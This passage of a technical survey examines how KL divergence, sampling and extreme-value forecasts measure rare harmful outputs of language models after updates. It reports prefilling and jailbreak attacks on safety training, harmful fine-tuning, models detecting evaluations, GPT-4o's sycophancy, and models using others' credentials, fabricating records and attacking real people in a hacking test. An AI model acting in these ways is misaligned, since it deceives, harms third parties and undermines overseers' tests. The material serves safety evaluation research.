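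The refusal tests used Qwen3-1.7B, the sentiment tests used GPT-2 small, and the exam tests used Qwen3-4B. In the two humanities rows, the medians are almost the same, but one maximum is 15 times the other. A developer who checked only typical prompts would see almost no difference between the two methods.

A divergence of 17.7 nats in this direction is extreme. If the original model were certain of its next token, the steered model would give that token a probability of about 2 in 100 million. In the science row, the highest 5% of measurements account for more than a third of the total divergence. The tail is still thinner than Markov's inequality allows. With a mean of 0.58, up to 19% of the measurements could have reached 3.09 nats, but only about 5% did.

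Zhang applied two pass rules with the same threshold of 0.001 nats. The first requires the mean divergence over the 32 ordinary prompts to be at or below the threshold, and the second requires this of every prompt. Refusal steering with Driver-OMP passed the mean rule in four of eight repetitions and the all-prompts rule in two, so half of the repetitions that passed on average exceeded the threshold on at least one prompt. Every other intervention in the table failed both rules in all eight repetitions.

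The refusal steering had low divergence because it made little of the intended change. Driver-OMP left about 93% of that change undone, and Coverage-Driver, which left about 80% undone, had a mean divergence eight times as high. Zhang did not measure divergence on harmful prompts, and the refusal score compares the probabilities of a few opening words, such as "Sorry" and "Sure". In the exam experiments, the interventions use a new vector for each question, and the questions used to measure divergence resemble those the interventions aim to change. The exam results therefore show how uneven divergence can be across similar prompts, but they do not test a fixed safety update.

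### Safety training and the first few tokens

Divergence can also be uneven within an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers. They used a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo without working safeguards to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. They then calculated KL(safety-trained ‖ base) at every token position in these answers for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

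Two further results suggest why such a shallow change is enough in ordinary use. The safety-trained Llama model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. The base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 16.4% when Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I cannot" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, so the base model could already complete a refusal without safety training.

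Qi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse and found a weakness. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

A mean per token dilutes a change confined to the first few tokens. A divergence over whole answers can also fail to reveal the weakness, because the chain rule weights each position by how often the updated model reaches it. Suppose an update destroys a model's ability to recover from a harmful opening and adds 5 nats of divergence after it. If the updated model writes such an opening on its own once in 10,000 answers, the change adds 0.0005 nats to D(x). An attacker who can supply the opening gets the full effect every time. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' theorem about recovery relies on the same fact.

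Qi and colleagues' own measurement avoids this problem because it uses harmful text that the safety-trained model would rarely write.

They then tried to extend the effect of safety training to later tokens. They trained the Llama model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. Its divergence from the base model rose at later positions. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer now succeeded 2.8% of the time, and those that supplied 40 tokens succeeded 4.5% of the time. On AdvBench, the success rate of an attack that searches for a harmful string to append to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's instruction-following score fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5.

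In this case a larger divergence meant a safer model, but only the attack tests could show that. Qi and colleagues therefore call KL divergence a neutral measure.

### Does divergence on harmful prompts track harm?

If divergence on ordinary prompts isn't very informative, a developer could measure it on harmful requests instead. Several fine-tuning studies have done this, and most found that models with larger divergence were also more harmful.

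Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and had it answer the HEx-PHI requests. They calculated KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) at each position in the fine-tuned model's own answers, so the sum over positions estimates D(x). The divergence was largest at the early tokens, and the harm rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

*DataShield* ranks harmless training examples by how strongly they push a model's activations towards compliance, then trains on the 1,000 highest or 1,000 lowest. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the highest-ranked examples from Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions, raised its harm rate on HEx-PHI from 5.86% to 91.00%. Training on the lowest-ranked examples, the low-risk data mentioned earlier, lowered the rate to 1.38%. The highest-ranked examples also caused a large KL divergence on the HEx-PHI requests, especially in the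 first tokens, but *DataShield* does not state which model comes first in the divergence.

Part of this agreement is a mathematical necessity, because the two-outcome bound sets a minimum divergence for any rise in harm. The following minimums assume that the measured rates are true averages under random sampling:

| Model and training | Harm before | Harm after | Least averaged divergence (nats) |
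|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2 steps on harmful examples | 1.5% | 22.4% | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 4 steps | 1.5% | 76.4% | 2.67 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6 steps | 1.5% | 87.9% | 3.32 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, highest-ranked Dolly data | 5.86% | 91.00% | 2.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowest-ranked Dolly data | 5.86% | 1.38% | 0.03 |

A divergence of 0.03 nats on these requests would therefore have ruled out a jump to 91%. The deeper safety training showed that divergence can also be high without such a jump, so a high value is only a reason to read the answers.

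Restraining the divergence and checking whether harm falls is a better test of cause and effect. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective to discourage divergence strongly at the first five tokens and only weakly after that. After training on harmful examples with this objective, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 4.6% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning. They also tested SAMSum, a harmless data set of conversations with summaries. Standard training on it raised the harm rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the restrained version raised it to 3.2% and scored almost as well on summaries. The restraint reduced performance more on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after standard training.

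*LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) protects the first tokens by changing the fine-tuning data. One version places the first six tokens of each answer in the question. Another adds a neutral phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", to both the question and the answer. Both versions leave the model less to learn about how answers begin. On harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests, KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) over the first four tokens was much lower for these models than for models trained by other methods. At tokens five to eight, the values were similar.

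The safety results after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum were:

| Training | Safe answers to direct requests | Safe answers to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.39% | 90.30% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 69.09% | 30.61% |
| Qi and colleagues' restraint | 69.70% | 36.06% |
| First tokens of the answer in the question | 94.85% | 49.39% |
| Neutral phrase in both | 96.67% | 56.67% |

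Liu and colleagues conclude that safety falls as the divergence over the first tokens grows. Their comparison supports this for direct requests, but it covers only one original model, two training sets and a few methods. The neutral phrase nearly restored the model's safety on direct requests, but on jailbreak versions (right-hand column) the safe rate was still 34 points below the original model's. A divergence measured on plainly worded requests is therefore also an average over a narrow set of prompts.

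The table also conflicts with Qi and colleagues' result. Their restraint on early tokens almost removed the damage from training on SAMSum in their own experiment but hardly helped in Liu and colleagues', although both experiments used the same model, training data and set of harmful requests. The benefit therefore seems to depend on other details of training, so the restraint needs checking in each setting.

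Liu and colleagues generated answers by always taking the most likely next token instead of sampling one at random, so the bounds on harm do not apply directly to those answers. If an update lowers the probability of a refusal's first token from 50.1% to 49.9%, the divergence is tiny, but the model may go from always starting with that token to never starting with it. A developer who deploys a model with this setting can see complete reversals on single prompts that a small D(x) would rule out under random sampling.

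The effect of fine-tuning on harmless data also varies between models. In Qi and colleagues' tests, standard training on SAMSum raised Llama's harm rate by about 22 points and Gemma's by only 0.2. A divergence threshold checked on one model may therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

### Training on some harmful prompts and testing on others

Safety training uses a limited set of harmful prompts, so its benefits may not extend to prompts that are worded differently. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested this with direct preference optimization. They started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without safety guardrails, trained them on a mixture of two public preference datasets, and tested them on AdvBench, SorryBench, HEx-PHI and five jailbreak attacks.

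Kumar and colleagues first filtered two public collections of answer pairs, keeping only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. Before filtering, 82.2% of the preferred answers in one collection were unsafe, because the label meant only that the other answer was worse. In the other collection, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because people had rejected them as unhelpful.

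The experiments also compared training in random order with a staged method that moves from easy examples to hard ones. An example counts as easy if, before training, the model's own answer is already more like the safe answer than the unsafe one. Averaged over the three models, with three training runs each, the staged method's harmful response rate on the outside prompts was 13.6 percentage points lower than random order's, and its jailbreak success rate was 16.5 points lower.

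Both methods used the same prompts and answers, and on two of the three models they took the same number of training steps. So the choice of training prompts alone does not determine how well safety carries over to other prompts. The comparison doesn't show which differences between the training and test prompts matter most. GPT-4o-mini filtered the training pairs and also judged the final answers, so any systematic error it makes would affect both training and testing.

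The staged method also makes a divergence harder to interpret. Direct preference optimization penalizes movement away from a reference model, and Kumar and colleagues replace that reference after each of the first two stages with the model they have just trained. The model can then stay close to its starting point within each stage while moving steadily away from the original. If the averaged divergence were 0.01 nats in each of three stages, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in mean harm to 0.07 per stage, or 0.21 in total. To get a tighter limit on the total change, a developer has to measure the final model's divergence from the original.

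## Estimates of rare failures, from sampled prompts to deployed systems

A developer can also skip the divergence and measure the updated model's harmful-output probability, h(x), directly. Rare failures usually call for this, because a tiny KL divergence still allows a large relative change in a small probability. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt harmfully once in a million samples, and D(x) on that prompt is 0.01 nats. The exact two-outcome bound then allows the updated model to answer harmfully as often as once in about 640 samples. An estimate of rare failures in the reference model therefore doesn't carry over to the updated model, even when the measured KL divergence is tiny.

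### Rare prompts and rare answers

A model with an average harm rate of one in 10,000 may answer one prompt in 10,000 harmfully every time, or it may answer every prompt harmfully once in 10,000 samples. If users send each prompt once, the expected number of harmful answers is the same. In the first case, an attacker has to find the dangerous prompt, but in the second, the attacker can send any prompt repeatedly and has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

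Safety tests often take a single answer per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures how much this misses. It tests five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set, none disguised with jailbreaks. For each request, each model gave one greedy answer (always taking the most likely next token) and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A separate judge model scored every answer for harm.

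| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed.

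With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. If the judge errs equally often on all five models' answers, the result for Olmo-3-7B limits false alarms to about 18% of requests for any model, so most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B must be real.

### Importance sampling

Ten thousand samples per prompt is too many for routine testing. Importance sampling needs fewer, because it takes answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Let v be the unsafe version and q the model under test. Then

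h(x) = E_{y∼v(·|x)} [ harm(y) · q(y|x) / v(y|x) ]

where harm(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the tested model was to write it.

Suppose h(x) is 0.0001 for the tested model and 0.5 for the unsafe one, and that both models divide the probability among harmful answers in the same way. Each harmful sample from the unsafe model then has a weight of 0.0002. About half of 500 such samples will be harmful, and the estimate will have a relative standard error of 4.5%. With 500 samples from the tested model instead, the tester would see no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

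Real unsafe versions write different harmful answers from the model under test, so the gain is smaller. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, the unsafe version is the tested model with a steering vector that weakens refusals. Two adjustments bring it closer to the tested model: mixing the two models' next-token probabilities, and using the unsafe version for only the first few tokens before switching back to the tested model. The second adjustment fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes how answers begin. An automatic search over 10% of the requests picks the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

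The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy on small sets of harmless but leading questions. It helped most with sycophancy, which was rarer.

The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so it could not directly check estimates far below one in 10,000. Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single run will usually underestimate the rate if the unsafe version rarely writes the harmful answers typical of the tested model. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

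### Interpolating towards an unsafe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a whole series of models between the safe one and an unsafe one. Their unsafe model is a copy of Qwen 3 4B without the internal direction that produces refusals. At each token, they blend the two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

blended logits = α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (unsafe logits)

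At α = 0 the blend is the unsafe copy, and at α = 1 it is the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, once the rate is below 50%. They therefore measure the rate where compliance is common and extend the line to α = 1. For example, if a blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the extended line gives about 0.03% for the original model.

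They tested the method on HarmBench requests that the original model refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to tell which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 samples. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it also beat importance sampling.

That test measures how well the method ranks prompts by risk, not how accurate its predicted rates are. A line that was too steep on every prompt could still rank them correctly. The importance sampling in the comparison was a basic version that drew every answer from the unsafe copy, without the mixing, switching and search that *Estimating Tail Risks* uses to reduce error. The straight line is a pattern observed in one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

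### Harmless rewording

To see how much the exact wording of a request matters, the researchers behind *Estimating Tail Risks* had Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. For a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the results were:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
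|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Each value in the right-hand column is the highest of 25 estimates, so some of the increase comes from picking the largest. But the increases are far too big for that to be the main explanation, and direct sampling from the riskiest rewrites quickly produced harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two-outcome bound implies a KL divergence of at least 3.8 nats between its answer distributions for the two wordings, about as much as for an update that raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.90.

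A test set with one wording of each request can miss most of the risk on the topics it covers. A KL check can miss it too, because an update that makes a model comply with one phrasing may leave the divergence on another phrasing close to zero.

### Forecasting from hundreds of prompts to 90,000

A deployed model receives far more prompts than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller sample to estimate how dangerous the worst of those prompts will be.

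The elicitation probability, h(x), can be defined for any behavior of interest. Let Q(n) be the level that h(x) exceeds on one prompt in n. Q(100) is roughly the highest value a tester should expect among 100 prompts, and Q(100,000) is roughly the highest among 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts can measure Q(100) but not Q(100,000), so the method has to extrapolate.

It first converts each probability into a score:

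ψ(x) = −log( −log h(x) )

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, says that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. In its tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is a straight-line function of the score:

log(1/n) = a · ψ_n + b

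Here ψ_n is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and a is negative. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, and converts the resulting score back into a probability.

Suppose the test gives Q(100) = 0.0001 and Q(1,000) = 0.001. In this case −log Q(n) falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The straight line means that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n:

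| Number of prompts | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each. To save compute, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model.

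The Gumbel method, which fits a line to the ten highest-scoring prompts, forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, starting at 100 prompts, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both of these figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the prompts gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

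A smaller test sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would get a harmful answer more than half the time. Another experiment used 100,000 ordinary instructions of the kind businesses give a chatbot, such as to act as a health assistant, and measured the probability that the model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of the highest probability for any prompt had an average error of 0.05.

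Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every prompt once. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. With 100,000 prompts and h(x) = 0.00001 on each, the chance is 63%.

### What a forecast assumes about prompts

The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may put it to new uses.

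If the developer knows an upper limit W on the density ratio, the forecast can still give a bound. Prompts that make up at most 1/(Wn) of the evaluation distribution can make up at most 1/n of deployment, so at most one deployment prompt in n can exceed Q(Wn). The developer should therefore use the forecast for Wn prompts rather than n. With W = 1,000 in the example above, a deployment of 1,000 prompts requires the forecast for a million, and the expected worst case rises from 0.001 to 0.054. Like the earlier bounds, this one fails for prompts that the evaluation distribution cannot produce.

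The method's second assumption is that the most extreme prompts continue the trend of the merely bad ones. The update described earlier, which raises harm from 0.01 to 0.90 on one prompt in 10,000, violates this assumption. A test of 1,000 prompts misses the affected class about 90% of the time. When it does, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them can't predict a jump to 0.90. The method is much better suited to risks that grow gradually with the number of prompts than to backdoors or narrow side effects of fine-tuning.

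*Estimating Tail Risks* also includes a forecast for unseen prompts. It used 30% of its 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random and each original request had 25 rewrites, so nearly every rewrite in the second group had another rewrite of the same request in the first. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show how well they work for new topics.

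### Estimating failures without finding one

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study rarity only across prompts. Their models always choose the most likely next token, so a given prompt either always produces the target token or never does. They generate prompts, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, from simple formal rules that draw each token independently.

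The models have only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion prompts through each model. They chose target tokens that appear between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for prompts that make the target token more likely, then correct for how unusual those prompts are. One changes each token independently and did better on the smaller models. The other changes tokens in combination, using a search adapted from a jailbreak algorithm, and did better on the larger ones.

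Another method estimates the probability of failure without searching for a bad prompt. It records the model's final internal activations on ordinary prompts and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. The estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. In the experiments, the method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

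Wu and Hilton still consider such methods important because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when a search fails to find an input that produces it. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the hash's probability is easy to work out by treating the output as random. Testers face a similar problem with Srivastava's hidden triggers. An estimate from activations would not depend on finding a trigger, but it would need the model's weights, and no one has shown that it works on a model with hidden triggers.

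They also propose covering prompts that a test distribution omits by defining a wider one that gives some probability, however small, to every input that might occur in deployment. Every density ratio would then be finite, but the ratios would be enormous, so the tester would need accurate estimates of extremely small probabilities. Current methods are far from this, since Wu and Hilton's experiments cover single tokens and independent prompt tokens in toy models. If such estimates become reliable, developers could also train models to lower the estimated probabilities.

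### Confidence bounds for one prompt

An estimate can be wrong in either direction, so a safety claim needs an upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* applies a standard one, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to repeated answers to a single prompt. If n independent samples contain no harmful answer, the upper end of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n

After 10,000 harmless answers, the tester can put an upper bound of 0.00037 on h(x). Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3.7 million harmless answers, all to the same wording.

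The paper's main contribution is the tree search described earlier, whose lower bound on h(x) holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. In one experiment, Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and its answers were classified as harmful or not using a list of chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search gave a lower bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Sampling with the same budget produced only about a dozen answers and an upper bound of 0.26.

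Those bounds differ by 13 orders of magnitude. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and a blunter version of the request, the bounds were 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.05. A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, and a better search does not reduce the upper bound. A developer who wants assurance about rare failures needs the upper bound, and the computation required to establish it grows in inverse proportion to the rate.

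### What OpenAI's tests missed in GPT-4o

Deployed systems show other ways a test average can mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

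OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not prevent the release. The model did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive results.

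A mismatch between test prompts and real ones explains only part of this failure, which came mostly from the choice of what to measure. The A/B test used real users' prompts but still missed the problem because it measured approval, which flattery tends to raise. Even a precise estimate of h(x) covers only the behavior that the tester has decided to count as harmful.

KL divergence has an advantage here because it registers any change in the answers, including changes nobody specified in advance. OpenAI's account does not report the KL divergence between the old and new versions, so it is unknown whether the measure would have given a warning. The update was meant to improve the model in several ways, and a harmless change of tone would also have raised the divergence.

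OpenAI also found that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change alone, by KL or any other measure, does not bound the combined model's behavior.

In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Harm that builds up over weeks may not appear in any single exchange, so both short-term feedback and a divergence averaged over separate prompts can miss it.

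### Models that recognize tests

Test prompts can also differ from real ones in a way that the model detects. Infobae's news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar real cases from anonymized records of OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

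In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the six models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Each model's rate was therefore at least 33.5 percentage points higher in the test. If these rates are true averages, the total variation distance between the test cases and the real ones, including the replies from tools, is at least 0.335 for every model. This difference remained even though Hsu and Arnesen had deliberately matched the two sets of cases.

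The models did 10.2 to 37.4 points worse in the test than in real use, the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well only when someone is watching. What a model thought the test was for seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as something to resist. These guesses were not assigned at random, so the cases that led to wrong guesses may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen note that the matching was approximate and that six models are a small sample.

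For a KL check, the fact that there is an error matters more than its direction. If the models recognize the sampled prompts as tests, the average KL divergence measures how much an update changed their behavior in tests. The update could change their behavior differently on prompts they take to be real, and the average would not bound that change.

More realistic tests should help, but OpenAI expects the problem to return with each generation of models. According to Infobae, models can recognize even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent replies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a related trend in pre-deployment tests. Several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

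OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for failures. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that had fabricated records. But the agents' findings depend on their access and resources and do not show how often the same failures occur in use, according to another news report, РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). A search can prove that a bad prompt exists, but a developer needs sampling or real records to learn how common it is.

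Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, while AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

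A model that thinks a test isn't real may think the same about deployment, so a developer can't dismiss a failure in testing for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

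## Methods that limit rare failures or bound every prompt

Testing can measure how often a finished model fails. A developer can also build a limit on failures into training or into the software that produces the answers. The weakest limits cover a fraction of known safety examples, and the strongest cover every prompt. Stronger limits require stronger assumptions, and some apply only to narrow tasks.

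### Limiting the fraction of safety examples that get worse

Chance-constrained fine-tuning, the method of Entesari and Fazlyab, is for a developer who wants to train a safety-trained model on a new task without losing its safe answers. The developer supplies a set of n safety examples, each a prompt with a known safe answer, and chooses two numbers. The threshold τ is the largest acceptable drop in the log-probability of a safe answer, and α is the fraction of examples that may exceed it:

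(1/n) · Σ_i 1{Δ_i > τ} ≤ α

Δ_i is the drop on example i, in nats, and 1{Δ_i > τ} is 1 if the drop exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Gradient-based training can't use this count directly, because a tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves it the same. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each term with a ramp that is never below it:

1{Δ_i > τ} ≤ max( 1 + β(Δ_i − τ), 0 )

The number β sets the ramp's steepness. If the ramp's average over the examples is at most α, the fraction of violations is too.

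The main experiments used τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With these values the ramp simplifies to 10 · max(Δ_i, 0), so the constraint keeps the average of the positive drops at or below 0.005 nats. By Markov's inequality, a developer would need the same limit to get this guarantee from the mean alone. The method therefore still controls an average in practice, although gains on some examples can no longer cancel losses on others. Over 5,000 examples, the constraint would allow one safe answer to lose 25 nats if no other answer lost anything.

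Let L be the loss on the new task, and let g be the ramp's average minus α, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction −∇L. The method instead takes the closest direction d for which ∇g · d ≤ −κg, where κ is a positive constant:

d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max( (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖², 0 )

If the ordinary step already meets the condition, λ is zero and the step does not change. Otherwise, the correction removes just enough of the movement towards a violation to meet the condition. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so to a first approximation a single step can use up the remaining slack but not exceed it. This holds only if g and its gradient are exact, but training estimates them from ten safety examples at a time. Sampling noise can therefore push the model past the limit, and adding a safety margin to g reduces that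 risk.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models. They first trained each one on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a new task, half of which they had replaced with harmful requests and answers. A classifier judged the models' answers to 700 held-out harmful prompts. When the new task was grade-school mathematics, the shares of harmful answers and of correct solutions were:

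| Fine-tuning method | Qwen-3.5-4B (harmful / correct) | Qwen-3.5-9B (harmful / correct) | Llama-3.1-8B (harmful / correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after safety training) | 35.0% / 17.0% | 54.6% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 17.5% |
| Standard | 63.7% / 63.3% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 89.4% / 35.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% / 54.2% | 61.3% / 31.7% | 82.4% / 35.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% / 13.5% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 77.8% / 17.3% |
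| Chance-constrained | 36.0% / 26.7% | 54.8% / 32.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

Under SafeGrad, which protects safety with a KL-based gradient, harm rose by 4 to 15 points. SafeLoRA edits the update after training to keep it consistent with earlier safety training. It limited harm, but the models learned almost no mathematics. Chance-constrained training kept harm within about a point and a half of its starting level and still raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. On a simpler task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy by less than two points compared with standard training, and harm was 34.0% instead of 54.6%.

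However, the method only preserves the safety of the model it starts from. As measured by this classifier, the initial safety training had raised Qwen-3.5-9B's harm rate from 43.4% to 54.6% and Llama's from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the constraint then kept both models near these higher rates. It also barely lowered harm scores on the worst prompts. For Qwen-3.5-4B on the sentiment task, the 99th percentile of the classifier's harm score was 0.95 with the constraint, compared with 0.96 before fine-tuning and 0.99 after standard fine-tuning.

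The allowed 5% is also a fraction of one safety data set, and the 700 test prompts came from the same public collection. If the prompts in that 5% were 20 times more common in deployment than in the data set, every deployment prompt could exceed the threshold. The constraint also tracks the probability of only one written answer per prompt, which can fall even if the model still refuses in different words. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own answers instead. Their method roughly doubles the time per training step. A variant that needs less computation reached similar accuracy but produced more harmful answers on two of the three tasks.

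### Searching for failures and training them away

Adversarial training directly targets the worst prompts. A red team of people or programs finds prompts that produce harmful answers. The developer trains the model until those prompts no longer work, and then the red team searches again.

The argument for this aim is that a low average failure rate is not enough, because a very capable system could do irreversible damage in a single failure. The worry is greatest when the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Erratic behavior on a strange input can also be harmful, but it doesn't systematically work against people's interests.

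A red team cannot test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can append about 10²⁷ different six-token strings to a single request. Searching for failures also tends to bring diminishing returns. For example, if finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, a year of searching finds about 25 failures, and users who together search a thousand times as long find about ten more.

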